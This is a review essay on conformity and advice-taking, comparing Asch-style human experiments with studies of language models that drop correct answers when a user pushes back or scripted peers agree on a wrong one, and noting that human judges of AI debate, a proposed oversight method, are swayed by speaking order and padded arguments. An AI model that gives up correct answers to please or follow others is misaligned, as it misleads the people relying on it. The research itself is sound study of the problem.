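If visible reasoning makes a model less likely to abandon its answer, reasoning the model didn't write should have the same effect. Huang and Zhang tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 21 versions of their arithmetic task. They replaced Sonnet's first reply with text they had written. One replacement gave the full calculation, the final value and the verdict (above or below the threshold), and another gave only the value and verdict. A scripted user then claimed to be fairly confident of the opposite, expressed doubt that the answer was right, or asked "Are you sure?"

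Pushback made Sonnet abandon a correct planted answer 4 to 6 points more often when it had the full calculation, and 17 to 32 points more often when it had only the value and verdict. Sonnet's replies suggest that this gap arose because it typically rechecked a few steps and kept the answer when it had the calculation, but started again from the beginning when it didn't. Most of its changes in the second case came from recalculations that it gave up partway through.

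Sonnet was responding to more than the steps. A text of similar length, with only an assurance that the work had been checked followed by the value and verdict, provided about a third of the protection when the user was confident of the opposite and about three-quarters when the user said the answer didn't seem right. This filler worked better than Ni's, perhaps because it included both an answer and an assurance that it was right.

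Huang and Zhang also planted calculations in which a mistake in one step led to a wrong verdict. Sonnet corrected itself less often after a faulty calculation than after a bare wrong value, by 29 percentage points when the user said the answer didn't seem right and by 41 when the user asked if it was sure. It could still tell good calculations from bad ones to some extent. After the first challenge it corrected 57% of the faulty calculations and abandoned 6% of the sound ones, and after the second it corrected 38% and abandoned 4%. In 39% of the replies the researchers sampled, Sonnet identified the bad step or gave its correct value, and all of these replies reached the right verdict.

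These results are narrower than Ni's in some ways. On six new versions of the program, a faulty calculation still made Sonnet less likely to abandon a wrong answer, but the protection that a sound calculation gave a right answer could have been due to chance. A full calculation made Haiku 4.5 more likely to give way when the user was confident of the opposite. For moral verdicts, adding a model's own rationale reduced the effect of a confident user by only 3 points across nine models. A model can check whether an arithmetic step is right, which may be why arithmetic offers more protection than a moral argument.

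### How certain the model was

Bayes' rule implies that a decision-maker should yield to contrary advice less often when it is more certain of its own answer. This can be checked in Ni's experiment on the placement of advice, which compares questions that Qwen got right in all seven trial runs with those it got right in only three to five. The figures below show the share of final answers that were wrong when the advice came after the answer options.

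| Questions | No advice | Bare wrong advice | Argued wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in all seven trial runs | 0.9% | 15.0% | 37.4% |
| Right in three to five | 14.8% | 50.2% | 63.6% |

Advice without an argument raised errors by 14 points on the first set and 35 on the second. When the advice included an argument, errors rose by 37 and 49 points. Being reliably right therefore protected Qwen much less against false arguments than against unsupported assertions.

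Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured the certainty of seven models by asking them the same ten-option question 50 or 100 times and checking how much each model's answers varied. They then gave each model four of the options, let it choose, and suggested a fifth that was always wrong. On economics questions, the models switched to the suggestion in 10.1% of cases on average when they had given the same answer every time, and in 37.6% when their answers had varied. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 7.0% and 77.2%. The gap was smaller on medical diagnosis, where the averages were 29.0% and 39.6%, and the open model Olmo 3.1 32B showed no gap on business questions. The researchers also counted switches from first answers that were already wrong, so not every switch was harmful.

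Guo and colleagues go too far in calling switching after perfectly consistent answers "pure sycophancy" and comparing it to normative influence in people. A model can give the same wrong answer a hundred times, so consistency doesn't show that it has no reason to reconsider. The main version of the prompt also used only the words "Consider this alternative option" and didn't attribute the option to the user. Shapira and colleagues tested the role of approval more directly by telling models either that the user would see their answer or that only an independent grader would. A user's wrong belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both cases. This is evidence that the models weren't trying to please the reader, although a habit of agreeing that was learned because it won approval in training could persist even when the user won't see the answer.

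Models defer less on questions they answer consistently, but they still defer. Huang and Zhang asked each model for its moral verdict on each story 21 times before any pushback. On stories where Sonnet 5 had given the same verdict every time, a confident user still made it change that verdict 17.5 percentage points more often. On the ten stories where its verdicts had been most divided, the increase was 91.7 points. The average increase over all 240 stories was 25.5 points, close to the first figure because Sonnet 5 found most of the stories clear-cut. A test made up mainly of questions a model finds easy will therefore understate how readily it defers on hard ones, where people are most likely to want its advice.

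## How many advisors agree, and what one dissenter changes

A decision-maker can more easily dismiss one advisor's disagreement as a mistake than the same wrong answer from several advisors. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch measured the effect of such agreement, using a question so easy that participants could see the right answer themselves.

### Asch's line judgements

In the experiment described in *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956), seven to nine male college students sat in a classroom and looked at two cards. One card had a single line and the other had three, one of which matched it in length. The students took turns calling out the number of the matching line. All but one were confederates, people secretly working for the experimenter. The real participant sat second to last, so he heard nearly everyone else answer first. The confederates answered six of the 18 comparisons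 correctly, including the first two, to seem trustworthy. On the other 12, the critical trials, they all gave the same wrong answer, which was off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. Asch told them to speak clearly and firmly, but not to argue with the participant or look at him.

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) reports that students who compared line lengths on their own were right more than 99% of the time. When the rest of the group gave a wrong answer, the 123 participants gave the same wrong answer 36.8% of the time, or about four or five times out of 12 on average. About a quarter of them never yielded, and a few yielded nearly every time.

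Most answers were therefore independent, even with a whole group against the participant. Accounts of the study often neglect this. The Psychologist reported that Richard Griggs, an emeritus professor at the University of Florida, had checked popular introductory textbooks and found their accounts of Asch increasingly misleading. Asch also did not show that those who yielded had stopped believing their eyes. In interviews afterwards, some said they had decided that the group was right. Others had not wanted to spoil the results, or had feared that the disagreement revealed some defect in themselves. Both kinds of influence that Deutsch and Gerard distinguished therefore seem to have played a part. Everyone who yielded underestimated how often they had done so.

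Asch also varied the number of confederates.

| Opponents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 3.6% | 13.6% | 31.8% | 35.1% | 35.2% | 37.1% | 35.1% | 31.2% |

Pressure to conform rose steeply as the number of opponents increased to three, then stopped rising. Breaking the group's unanimity had a much larger effect than shrinking the group from 15 to three. When one other person gave the right answers, participants made a quarter as many errors.

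To test whether the ally helped by being right or just by disagreeing with the group, Asch planted dissenters who were also wrong. A dissenter who chose a line closer to the right length than the group's choice reduced the group's effect by about a third. A dissenter who chose the worst line on the card cut errors to 9%, which suggests that disagreement alone was enough for most participants to resist the group.

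In one version, the ally answered correctly for six trials and then joined the majority. Participants then yielded about as often as those who had never had an ally. Errors rose less when the ally instead left the room, supposedly to meet the dean.

### Replications

*The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports that Bond and Smith's 1996 meta-analysis includes 44 strict replications of Asch's conformity experiment, with an average error rate of 25%. Franzen and Mader also repeated the experiment with 210 people recruited on the campus of the University of Bern. Each sat with five confederates and made ten comparisons, six of them critical. Participants gave wrong answers on 33% of the critical trials, compared with 25% in a second group that earned one Swiss franc for every correct answer.

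Franzen and Mader call the first figure a perfect replication of Asch's 36.8%. That claim is too strong, because some of their lines were close in length and they didn't test anyone judging the lines alone. The error rate ranged from 10% on one critical trial to 47% on another, and some errors on the harder trials may have been simple misjudgements of length. Still, the error rate was close to zero when the confederates answered correctly, so the group clearly had a large effect.

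The effect of payment is less settled. Franzen and Mader cite an experiment by Baron and colleagues with 90 participants, in which payment reduced conformity on easy tasks and increased it on hard ones. This makes sense if people were using the group as evidence, since someone who wants to be right doesn't need other people's answers when the question is easy but may need them when it is hard.

### Replacing the confederates with text

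Researchers can run a version of Asch's experiment on a language model by writing the confederates' lines into its prompt. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, built a dialogue in which every other participant gives the same wrong answer before the model answers. They used only factual questions that the model had answered correctly on its own. In a control condition, the other participants gave random answers, so there was no majority to follow.

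Scripted peers are less artificial for a model than for a person, because a model also receives real peers' answers as text. The questions are a bigger difference from Asch's experiments. His participants were almost certain of the right answer, whereas models usually face exam questions or logic puzzles that they get right only some of the time. A model that got such a question right once may have been guessing, in which case it has good reason to defer to six peers who disagree.

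### BenchForm

An early benchmark of this kind was BenchForm, which Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) introduced in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*. It has 3,299 multiple-choice questions, mostly requiring reasoning, and five protocols:

- Raw: the model answers alone.
- Correct Guidance: six peers give the right answer first.
- Wrong Guidance: six peers give the same wrong answer first.
- Trust: the peers are right in several earlier rounds and wrong in the last.
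- Doubt: the peers are wrong in the earlier rounds and right in the last.

For the last three protocols, the conformity rate is the share of questions that the model got right alone but wrong with the peers present. Under Wrong Guidance, the protocol closest to Asch's experiment, the rate was 14.7% for Meta's Llama3-70B, 24.4% for GPT-4o and 95.3% for the small model Qwen2-7B. Under Trust, the rate was higher for Llama3-70B (44.4%) and GPT-4o (37.9%). This increase is not obviously a fault, since advisors with a good record deserve more weight.

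The benchmark's best-known result on group size is that Llama3-70B's conformity rate fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when the majority shrank from six peers to three. This result comes from the Doubt protocol, in which the united peers are wrong in the earlier rounds and right in the last, the round that counts. A rate of 69.9% means that Llama usually rejected an answer it would have given on its own, presumably because the six peers endorsing it had been wrong before. To reduce the majority to three, Weng and colleagues gave the other three peers the opposite history, right in the earlier rounds and wrong in the last. The fall therefore shows that Llama distrusted a united group with a bad record more than a divided one. Although it resembles Asch's finding, it doesn't show that Llama resists a small wrong majority better than a large one.

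Much of the change came when the first peer dissented, as in Asch's experiment. For Qwen2-72B, however, the first dissenter raised the rate from 30.0% to 39.9%. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Are wrong majorities more persuasive than right ones?

Qu and colleagues used 2,500 questions from seven datasets and found that unanimously wrong peers increased harmful revision much more than unanimously right peers increased beneficial revision. Both increases are measured against a "mixed" condition that was not neutral, because three of the six peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

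The two changes from that baseline are unequal. In the mixed condition, the right answer leads any wrong option by at least two votes. Starting from a two-vote lead, the right answer falls six votes behind if all six peers are wrong, a swing of eight, and moves six ahead if all six are right, a swing of four. If every vote counted equally, the all-wrong group should have about twice the effect of the all-right group.

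A united wrong group did in fact have about twice the effect of a united right group, at least in log odds, the scale on which equal votes add up. Qu and colleagues estimate that the wrong group multiplied the odds of a harmful revision by 28.5 and that the right group multiplied the odds of a beneficial one by 5.2. They describe the first effect as five times larger, but odds ratios multiply, so the comparison should use their logarithms, which are 3.35 and 1.65. The different starting points would therefore produce roughly the pooled result without any special weakness for wrong answers.

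The four models also behaved too differently for the pooled result to describe any one of them.

| Model | Harmful revision, mixed → all wrong | Beneficial revision, mixed → all right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% → 95.5% | 55.6% → 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% → 79.6% | 44.0% → 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% → 61.3% | 24.4% → 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% → 18.4% | 3.2% → 5.0% |

Qwen followed a unanimous group almost every time, whether the group was right or wrong. Its harmful revisions rose more than its beneficial ones only because they started from a lower rate. Mistral's beneficial revisions rose more than its harmful ones, and Gemma barely responded to the advisors. Of the four models, only Llama fits the paper's title well, though its wrong answers probably came from harder questions.

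Looking only at questions that the models first got wrong avoids both the baseline and the difference in difficulty. On these questions, a united wrong group moved the models to its answer in 56.8% of cases, compared with 51.5% for a united right group. The real gap may be larger, because some models may already have held the wrong group's answer and so could not switch to it. Wrong groups may therefore be slightly more persuasive, although a question that a model gets wrong is, almost by definition, one where it was unlikely to choose the right answer. Six peers with no opinion would have been a fairer baseline. Qu and colleagues tested this and found that the models still changed 25.3% of their answers, but the paper doesn't separate harmful from beneficial changes.

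### One ally or several

Asch's most striking result was how much one ally helped. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) looked for the same effect in 12 open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. Seven scripted peers each gave an answer letter without reasons, and the researchers replaced one to five of them with allies who gave the right answer. Each model saw only questions it had answered correctly alone, and the prompt did not include its earlier answers. The table shows how often the models adopted the majority's wrong answer when the peers had no group labels.

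| Allies among seven peers | Small (up to 4 billion) | Medium (7 to 14 billion) | Large (27 billion and up) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

The large models yielded less with each ally. Small and medium models hardly improved until a third ally narrowed the wrong answer's lead to four votes to three. They mostly abandoned the wrong answer once a fourth ally put it in the minority. One ally made five of the 12 models slightly more likely to yield. In Asch's 1951 report, one ally cut the rate of yielding among human subjects from about 32% to 5.5%.

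Soffer and colleagues describe the smaller models as following a majority-count rule. This fits the numbers reasonably well, though the decline starts before the majority switches from one answer to the other. It would also explain why one ally does so little, because the right answer still loses six votes to one. Vote-counting can't explain how Asch's participants behaved, since they faced an equally lopsided count. An ally seems to have shown them that someone else saw what they saw, or that disagreeing was acceptable.

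The large models' steady decline in conformity looks more like Asch's result, but they conformed little to begin with, and one ally reduced their conformity by only about one percentage point. The kind of task may also matter. Soffer and colleagues cite earlier studies with conflicting results. In one, a few correct peers reduced conformity on visual tasks, while in another, a single correct ally increased it in most models on multiple-choice questions. Zhu and colleagues found that a dissenter with a different wrong answer reduced conformity, which matches Asch's finding.

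When Soffer and colleagues asked the models to reason before answering, the sharp drop in the small models became gradual, from 14.3% with no allies to 5.5% with five.

### What remains after a model yields

The models in the ally experiment could not see their own first answers. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) tested how much that matters when a group disagrees with the model. Their questions had two steps. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is, a model must first work out that the country is Spain. After the model answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave a wrong answer taken from a different fact, such as Rome. The model then answered again, with its first answer either visible or replaced by "(answer submitted)".

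| Model | Yielded, answer visible | Yielded, answer hidden | Premise reading, visible | Premise reading, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

Hiding a model's own first answer from it made three of the four models yield to their peers more often, and the smaller Qwen much more often. This extends what Kumaran and colleagues found with a single advisor. Llama yielded less often, perhaps partly because it received the peers' answers in a different format. A low conformity rate may therefore depend on the model seeing its first answer, which another system might not show it.

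The last two columns describe only the cases in which the model yielded. Ni and Zou used the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal activity into the words it is disposed to produce. They checked whether the unspoken intermediate step (Spain) ranked among the top 100 entries in the model's vocabulary when it began its second answer. The reading is how much more often the intermediate step ranked there than an unrelated country or city did, with 0 meaning no difference and 1 the maximum.

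A premise of the original answer thus remained readable. Ni and Zou had first tried to read the answer itself, as a multiple-choice letter, but the method failed a basic check. When a coordinator told the model which letter to report regardless of its own view, the readout did not rank the model's own letter first in any of 1,000 cases.

The evidence does not establish that the models privately still disagreed. The readings with the first answer hidden show that a model can work out the original premise from the question alone, just as a person asked about the Sagrada Familia might think of Spain. The premise behind the peers' answer was readable too. Pushing the models' internal activity towards the original premise gives somewhat better evidence, since it restored the original answer in 41% of cases for the smaller Qwen and 19% for the larger one, compared with 8% and 9% for an unrelated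 premise. However, the researchers chose the strength of the push after seeing the results, and it did nothing in Gemma or Llama. A reading near zero proves little either, because the readings also collapsed when the coordinator ordered models to state a given answer.

A model that joins the majority may still hold some of the information it needs to answer correctly. To test whether this information could improve group decisions, Ni and Zou had three copies of each of four models debate. For all four models, in the first round after the copies saw one another's answers, a vote based on readings of their internal states was less accurate than a vote based on their stated answers.

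### Copies of one model are not independent witnesses

Agreement is good evidence only when the people who agree could have made different mistakes. Suppose three advisors each answer two-option questions correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right in 0.7³ = 34.3% of cases and all three are wrong in 0.3³ = 2.7%. When they agree, the chance that they are right is therefore

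0.343 ÷ (0.343 + 0.027) = 93%

If the three are copies of one model and always give the same answer, they are right 70% of the time, just as one copy would be. Real copies fall between this case and full independence, because models choose their words partly at random. The middle row below assumes that the three share a single answer on half the questions and err independently on the rest.

| Three advisors | How often all agree | Right when all agree |
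|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 93% |
| Share one answer half the time | 69% | 76% |
| Always share one answer | 100% | 70% |

A decision-maker who is 85% sure of the opposite answer should accept the independent advisors' answer but reject that of the other two groups. The three groups may look identical in a prompt, with three names each followed by the same letter. Unanimity is also most common in the group where it provides the least evidence.

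Asking three copies of a model is much like asking the model three times, so their agreement mostly shows how consistent it is. Copies also rarely have the chance to mislead one another about things they all know. On facts that the model knew, Ni and Zou found only 29 cases in which a copy of Llama dropped a right answer for another copy's wrong one, and no more than six for each of the other models. The greater danger is a gap in the model's knowledge that leads every copy to make the same mistake, so that none dissents. Advisors built on different models can also share mistakes if they learned from the same texts, and advisors become less independent when they hear each other before answering.

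By the same reasoning, someone who judges lines correctly 99% of the time, and believes that everyone else does so independently, should be persuaded by just two people who agree on another line. Asch's participants gave wrong answers only 13.6% of the time when facing two opponents, so they gave the group far less weight than independent witnesses would deserve. Many of those who yielded did so even though they suspected that the others were victims of an optical illusion, or "sheep" following the first speaker. The others were indeed following the first confederate, who had the answers on a small card.

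## Order of advice in human judgement

Asch's participants had to answer after nearly everyone else. Outside his laboratory, people often have more control over the order. A doctor can read a scan before or after seeing a computer's output. A committee must decide which of two opposing experts to hear first, and its members can write down their views privately or state them aloud in turn. Each of these choices affects how easily a wrong suggestion spreads, but for different reasons.

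### Advice before or after one's own estimate

In Yaniv's experiments, people gave an estimate before they saw any advice. Showing them the advice first risks anchoring, in which people's estimates drift towards a number they have just seen. Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1974 that this can happen even when people know the number is irrelevant.

Koehler and Beauregard (2006), in *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis*, compared showing people advice before and after they made their own guess. At the University of Waterloo, 88 students dated 100 historical events, such as the completion of the Empire State Building, with advice from an earlier student of average accuracy. Half of them guessed, saw the advice and then gave a final estimate. The other half saw the advice first, then gave the guess they thought they would have made without it, and then a final estimate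 that could take the advice into account. All the students also rated the chance that the true year was close to the suggested one (within ten years for a suggested date of 1920).

| | Guessed first | Saw the advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Own guess, median distance from the advice | 55 years | 20 years |
| Final estimate, median distance from the advice | 21 years | 12 years |
| Average confidence in the advice | 48.8% | 54.4% |

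Students who saw the advice first could not set it aside. Their supposedly independent guesses were about as close to the advice as the final estimates of students who had used it on purpose. They also trusted the advice more, although the true year was within the stated range for only 15 of the 100 events.

Koehler and Beauregard call this extra trust an illusion of confirmation. The advice pulls a person's guess towards it, and the person then takes the closeness of the two as a sign that the advice is right. The difference in confidence disappeared once they allowed for how close the students' guesses were to the advice, which supports this explanation. Two earlier experiments found similar increases in confidence, of three and five percentage points. In one of them, some students first rated how much the advice had influenced them. Their most common answer was the maximum, 10 out of 10,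 but they trusted the advice as much as students who had not given a rating. Evidently, people can know that advice has influenced them and still underestimate how much.

Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, found that people who saw advice first gave fewer estimates close to it than people who guessed first and then revised. They were also more likely to judge the advice unfavourably. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, 605 people in one of the five studies guessed ages from photographs online, and half of them received the advice before they saw the photograph. Those who saw the advice first started from the suggested age but then moved a little above or below it, which the researchers call a push-away effect.

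The choice of advice probably explains much of the conflict. Rader and colleagues gave participants the median guess of a separate group. Independent guesses tend to cluster around the median, so someone who guessed first would often have found that the advice matched their own guess, and trusted it more. Koehler and Beauregard used one student's guesses about obscure dates, so someone who guessed first usually found a large disagreement. In both cases, an independent guess gave people something to compare the advice with. This helps protect against badly wrong advice, which is usually far from what a person would have guessed alone.

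Rader and colleagues tested whether guessing before seeing advice protects people from bad advice. Some of the 1,232 participants received a suggestion that was much too high or too low, such as an age of 20 or 60 for a 40-year-old man. Those who saw the bad advice first stayed near it and became less accurate. Those who guessed first were more accurate whether the advice was good or bad, so the researchers recommend forming an opinion before asking for advice. Either order was better than having no advice.

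### AI advice and professional judgement

Wrong advice can mislead even experienced professionals. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. The suggestions were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating only 19.8% of the time, down from 79.7%. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their rate still dropped to 45.5%, from 82.3%. The experiment did not vary the order of advice.

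Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, varied when advice appeared in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists. Each looked at X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI system put a red flag beside any finding it considered at least 60% likely. Eleven of the radiologists saw the flags at once, and eight saw them only after recording a provisional diagnosis. The first group accepted 71% of flagged findings and the second 65%. Both figures are high, since a panel of experts judged only 52% of the flagged findings to be present.

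A difference of six points among 19 people could easily be chance, but the findings near the 60% cut-off are better evidence. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of the findings it rated just below the cut-off and 48% of those just above. Among those who decided first, the figures were 25% and 40%. The X-ray evidence can hardly have differed much between findings just below and just above the cut-off, so most of each jump must come from the flag. Order mattered mainly for findings that did not need urgent care. For critical findings, the two groups accepted 67% and 65% of the flags.

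Deciding first made the radiologists less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They changed only 70 of 10,560 provisional diagnoses, or about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI, which is an extreme form of egocentric discounting. For findings on which radiologists seldom disagree, the group that saw the AI's flags at once was right 96% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 94% for the group that decided first. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. If these differences are real, seeing the AI's answer first lowers accuracy by four points when the AI is wrong and raises it by two when the AI is right, so it improves average accuracy if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. The AI in this study was right on 94% of all findings. However, the differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the calculation treats every error as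 equally serious.

A more recent trial also found little advantage in deciding first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American doctors written cases and a customised version of OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4. Doctors who read the model's analysis before giving their own scored 85%, and those who read it afterwards scored 82%, compared with 75% without AI. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher, and this gap is less likely to be due to chance. The model alone scored close to 90%, so doctors had good reason to rely on it. The researchers did not plant wrong advice, although doctors' scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after they consulted the model.

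*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reported a clearer benefit from deciding first, but its figures need careful interpretation. In the study, 86 members of the public judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. An AI system judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly. In one condition, participants saw the AI's verdict beside the photographs. In another, they decided first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted them. Participants accepted wrong advice in 2.12% of responses in the first condition and 0.9% in the second.

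The second figure leaves out everyone who made the same mistake as the AI on their own, because they never saw its verdict. The paper's percentages imply that the AI was wrong 258 times in each condition. Participants who saw its verdict from the start agreed with it 73 times. Those who decided first made the same mistake unaided 66 times and gave up a right answer another 31 times, for a total of 97 wrong answers. Kokje and colleagues report that deciding first led to more wrong answers when the AI was wrong, but add that it gives better results if they exclude the 66 unaided mistakes. That comparison is unfair because the other condition also includes people who would have made the same mistake alone. Across all pairs, accuracy was similar in the two conditions.

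Deciding before hearing advice is sound when the advisor may be badly wrong and the decision-maker has some ability to notice. It is much less clearly right when the advisor is usually better than the decision-maker, because people who have already committed to an answer also reject good advice.

### Which of several advisors comes first

If two advisors disagree and their errors are independent, Bayes' rule gives the same result whichever speaks first. People's judgements, however, often depend on the order. This is called a primacy effect when whatever comes first has more influence, and a recency effect when whatever comes last does.

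Koehler and Beauregard's students shifted their guesses towards advice they had seen before guessing. When they then combined the advice with what they called their own guess, they gave their own guess a weight of 0.68, compared with 0.62 among students who had guessed first. The early advice gained no extra weight at this stage, so a primacy effect does not seem to explain its influence.

Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model, published in 1992, describes how either effect can arise when people hear several pieces of evidence in turn:

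*S*ₖ = *S*ₖ₋₁ + *w*ₖ[*s*(*x*ₖ) − *R*]

- *S*ₖ is the strength of a person's belief in a claim after *k* pieces of evidence, from 0 to 1.
- *S*ₖ₋₁ is the strength of that belief just before the latest piece, and *S*₀ is where it started.
- *x*ₖ is the latest piece of evidence, and *s*(*x*ₖ) is how strongly the person thinks it supports or opposes the claim.
- *R* is the reference point with which the person compares the evidence.
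- *w*ₖ is the weight of the adjustment, from 0 to 1.

The reference point depends on the task. When people estimate a quantity, they compare each suggestion with their current estimate, so *R* = *S*ₖ₋₁. The model then applies the usual weight of advice to one advisor after another (with *S* now measured on the same scale as the quantity). Someone who starts at 100 and gives each advisor a weight of 0.3 ends at 94.6 after hearing 160 and then 40, but at 105.4 after hearing 40 and then 160. The last advisor has more influence because the second adjustment reduces the effect of the first.

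When people judge whether a claim is true, they treat evidence as either for or against it. *R* is then 0, and *s*(*x*ₖ) runs from −1 to +1. Hogarth and Einhorn assumed that opposing evidence lowers belief most when belief is strong, and supporting evidence raises it most when belief is weak. The weight is α*S*ₖ₋₁ for opposing evidence and β(1 − *S*ₖ₋₁) for supporting evidence, where α and β describe how sensitive the person is to each kind.

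Suppose a collector gives a painting a 0.5 chance of being genuine. One expert argues that it is genuine (+0.5) and another that it is not (−0.5). The collector is fully sensitive to both, so α and β are 1. If the supporting expert speaks first, belief rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, then falls to 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. The table also shows the results for the reverse order and for a collector who gives the second expert only a third as much attention.

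| Order | After the first expert | After both, full attention | After both, less attention to the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| For, then against | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Against, then for | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.375 |

If the collector gives both experts full attention, the last one has more influence. The collector's final belief differs between the two orders by the product of the experts' strengths, here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, whatever the collector believed at the start. If attention fades, the first expert can have more influence. In this example, that happens when the second expert gets less than two-thirds of the attention given to the first.

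The effect of order also depends on when people make their judgement. Hogarth and Einhorn expected the last piece of evidence to have the most influence in short, simple sequences if people update their belief after each piece. If people wait until the end, the first piece may have the most influence because they start from it and adjust too little for the rest. The model's flexibility is also a weakness, because with suitable weights it can fit an advantage for either the first or the last piece. It therefore makes a firm prediction only when the task and the timing are specified in advance.

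In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found an apparent advantage for the first speaker among human judges. They examined a proposal for supervising AI in which two systems argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Each of 369 people read one debate about a detective story. One language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, in six alternating turns. The judges gave a verdict only at the end and earned a bonus if it was right.

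Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. In most of the debates, the researchers had made one side's arguments more persuasive, for example with padding or jargon. In the unaltered debates, which 72 people judged, the gap was wider (75% and 32%). Overall, judges chose the side that spoke first about 61% of the time, even though the other side had the last word.

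The design used by Liu and colleagues cannot show that speaking order caused the 22-point gap they attribute to it. There were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so one pair may have been easier to judge. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy on the four stories was 72%, 66%, 51% and 29%. Splitting the stories into two pairs gives a gap of 8, 14 or 29 points, depending on the pairing. If those differences reflect only how hard each story was, difficulty alone could produce a gap as large as 22 points. Swapping the speakers within each story would show whether order has an effect of its own.

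### When advisors hear one another

Even advisors who reason well can mislead one another if they speak in turn. Economists call the result an information cascade. Suppose an urn is equally likely to contain two red balls and one blue, or two blue and one red. People take turns to draw a ball, look at it in private, put it back and announce which colour they think is in the majority. Each ball drawn has a two in three chance of being the majority colour.

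The first person has no other evidence, so they announce the colour they drew. The second person can work out what the first one drew. If the second draw matches, they agree. If it doesn't, the evidence is evenly balanced, and we can assume that they announce their own colour. Now suppose that both have said "red" and the third person draws blue. The two red draws each double the odds of a red majority, and the blue draw halves them:

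odds of red = 2 × 2 × ½ = 2 to 1

The third person should therefore ignore their own draw and say "red", which has a two-thirds chance of being right. This holds even if the second person would have tossed a coin when the evidence was balanced, although the odds of red are then only 1.25 to 1.

After that, the announcements add no information. The fourth person knows that the third would have said "red" after drawing either colour, so the fourth is in the same position as the third and should also say "red", as should everyone after them. The first two draws are both misleading with a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and then everyone is wrong. They are both right with a probability of 4/9. In the remaining 4/9 of cases, the first two people disagree, their announcements cancel out, and the third person is in the same position as the first. Right cascades are therefore four times as common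 as wrong ones, and a long line of people settles on the right answer 80% of the time.

That is better than the 67% one person achieves alone, but it wastes most of the group's information. Fifteen people who wrote down their guesses privately and took a majority vote would be right 91% of the time. Delphi surveys, which question experts in rounds, also collect first answers privately. For someone outside the group, fifteen matching announcements in a cascade give no more evidence than the two that began it, much like matching answers from several copies of one model.

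Anderson and Holt tested the theory in 1997, using containers of coloured balls and paying participants for correct guesses. Cascades formed in most rounds where the draws made one possible, and some were wrong. Participants who ignored their own draws were usually following Bayes' rule. Unlike Asch's participants, they had only weak evidence of their own.

A cascade depends on people hearing each other's conclusions without the evidence behind them. If people announced the colour they had drawn instead of their conclusion, the fifteenth person would know all fifteen draws and could do as well as the private vote. Real groups usually discuss their reasons, so they should be less prone to pure cascades, but they may still give too much influence to the first advocate, the member who first argues for a particular decision. Weisband studied this in 1992 in groups that met face to face or communicated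 by computer. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) cites that work for the claim that a team's decision often depends less on who is best informed than on who speaks first, and reports a similar bias among language models.

When the final decision in an ordinary meeting matches the first proposal, that is weak evidence that speaking first influenced the decision. The first speaker may be the most senior or best informed person there, or may hold a view that most of the group already shared. To separate these explanations from the effect of speaking first, an experimenter has to choose the first speaker at random.

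An advisor can also lose independence by hearing the decision-maker's opinion first. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 was supposed to analyse each case independently even when the doctor had answered first. In a later check of 58 cases, its list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's initial suggestions 48% of the time when it had seen the doctor's answer, compared with 3% when it had not. A doctor who took this agreement as confirmation would partly be relying on their own opinion.

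## Order of advice in language models

Researchers can ask a language model the same question again and change only the order of the advice, because the model retains nothing between separate prompts. They have varied where advice appears in a prompt, whether it comes before or after the model answers, and which model in a group responds first.

### Placement within a prompt

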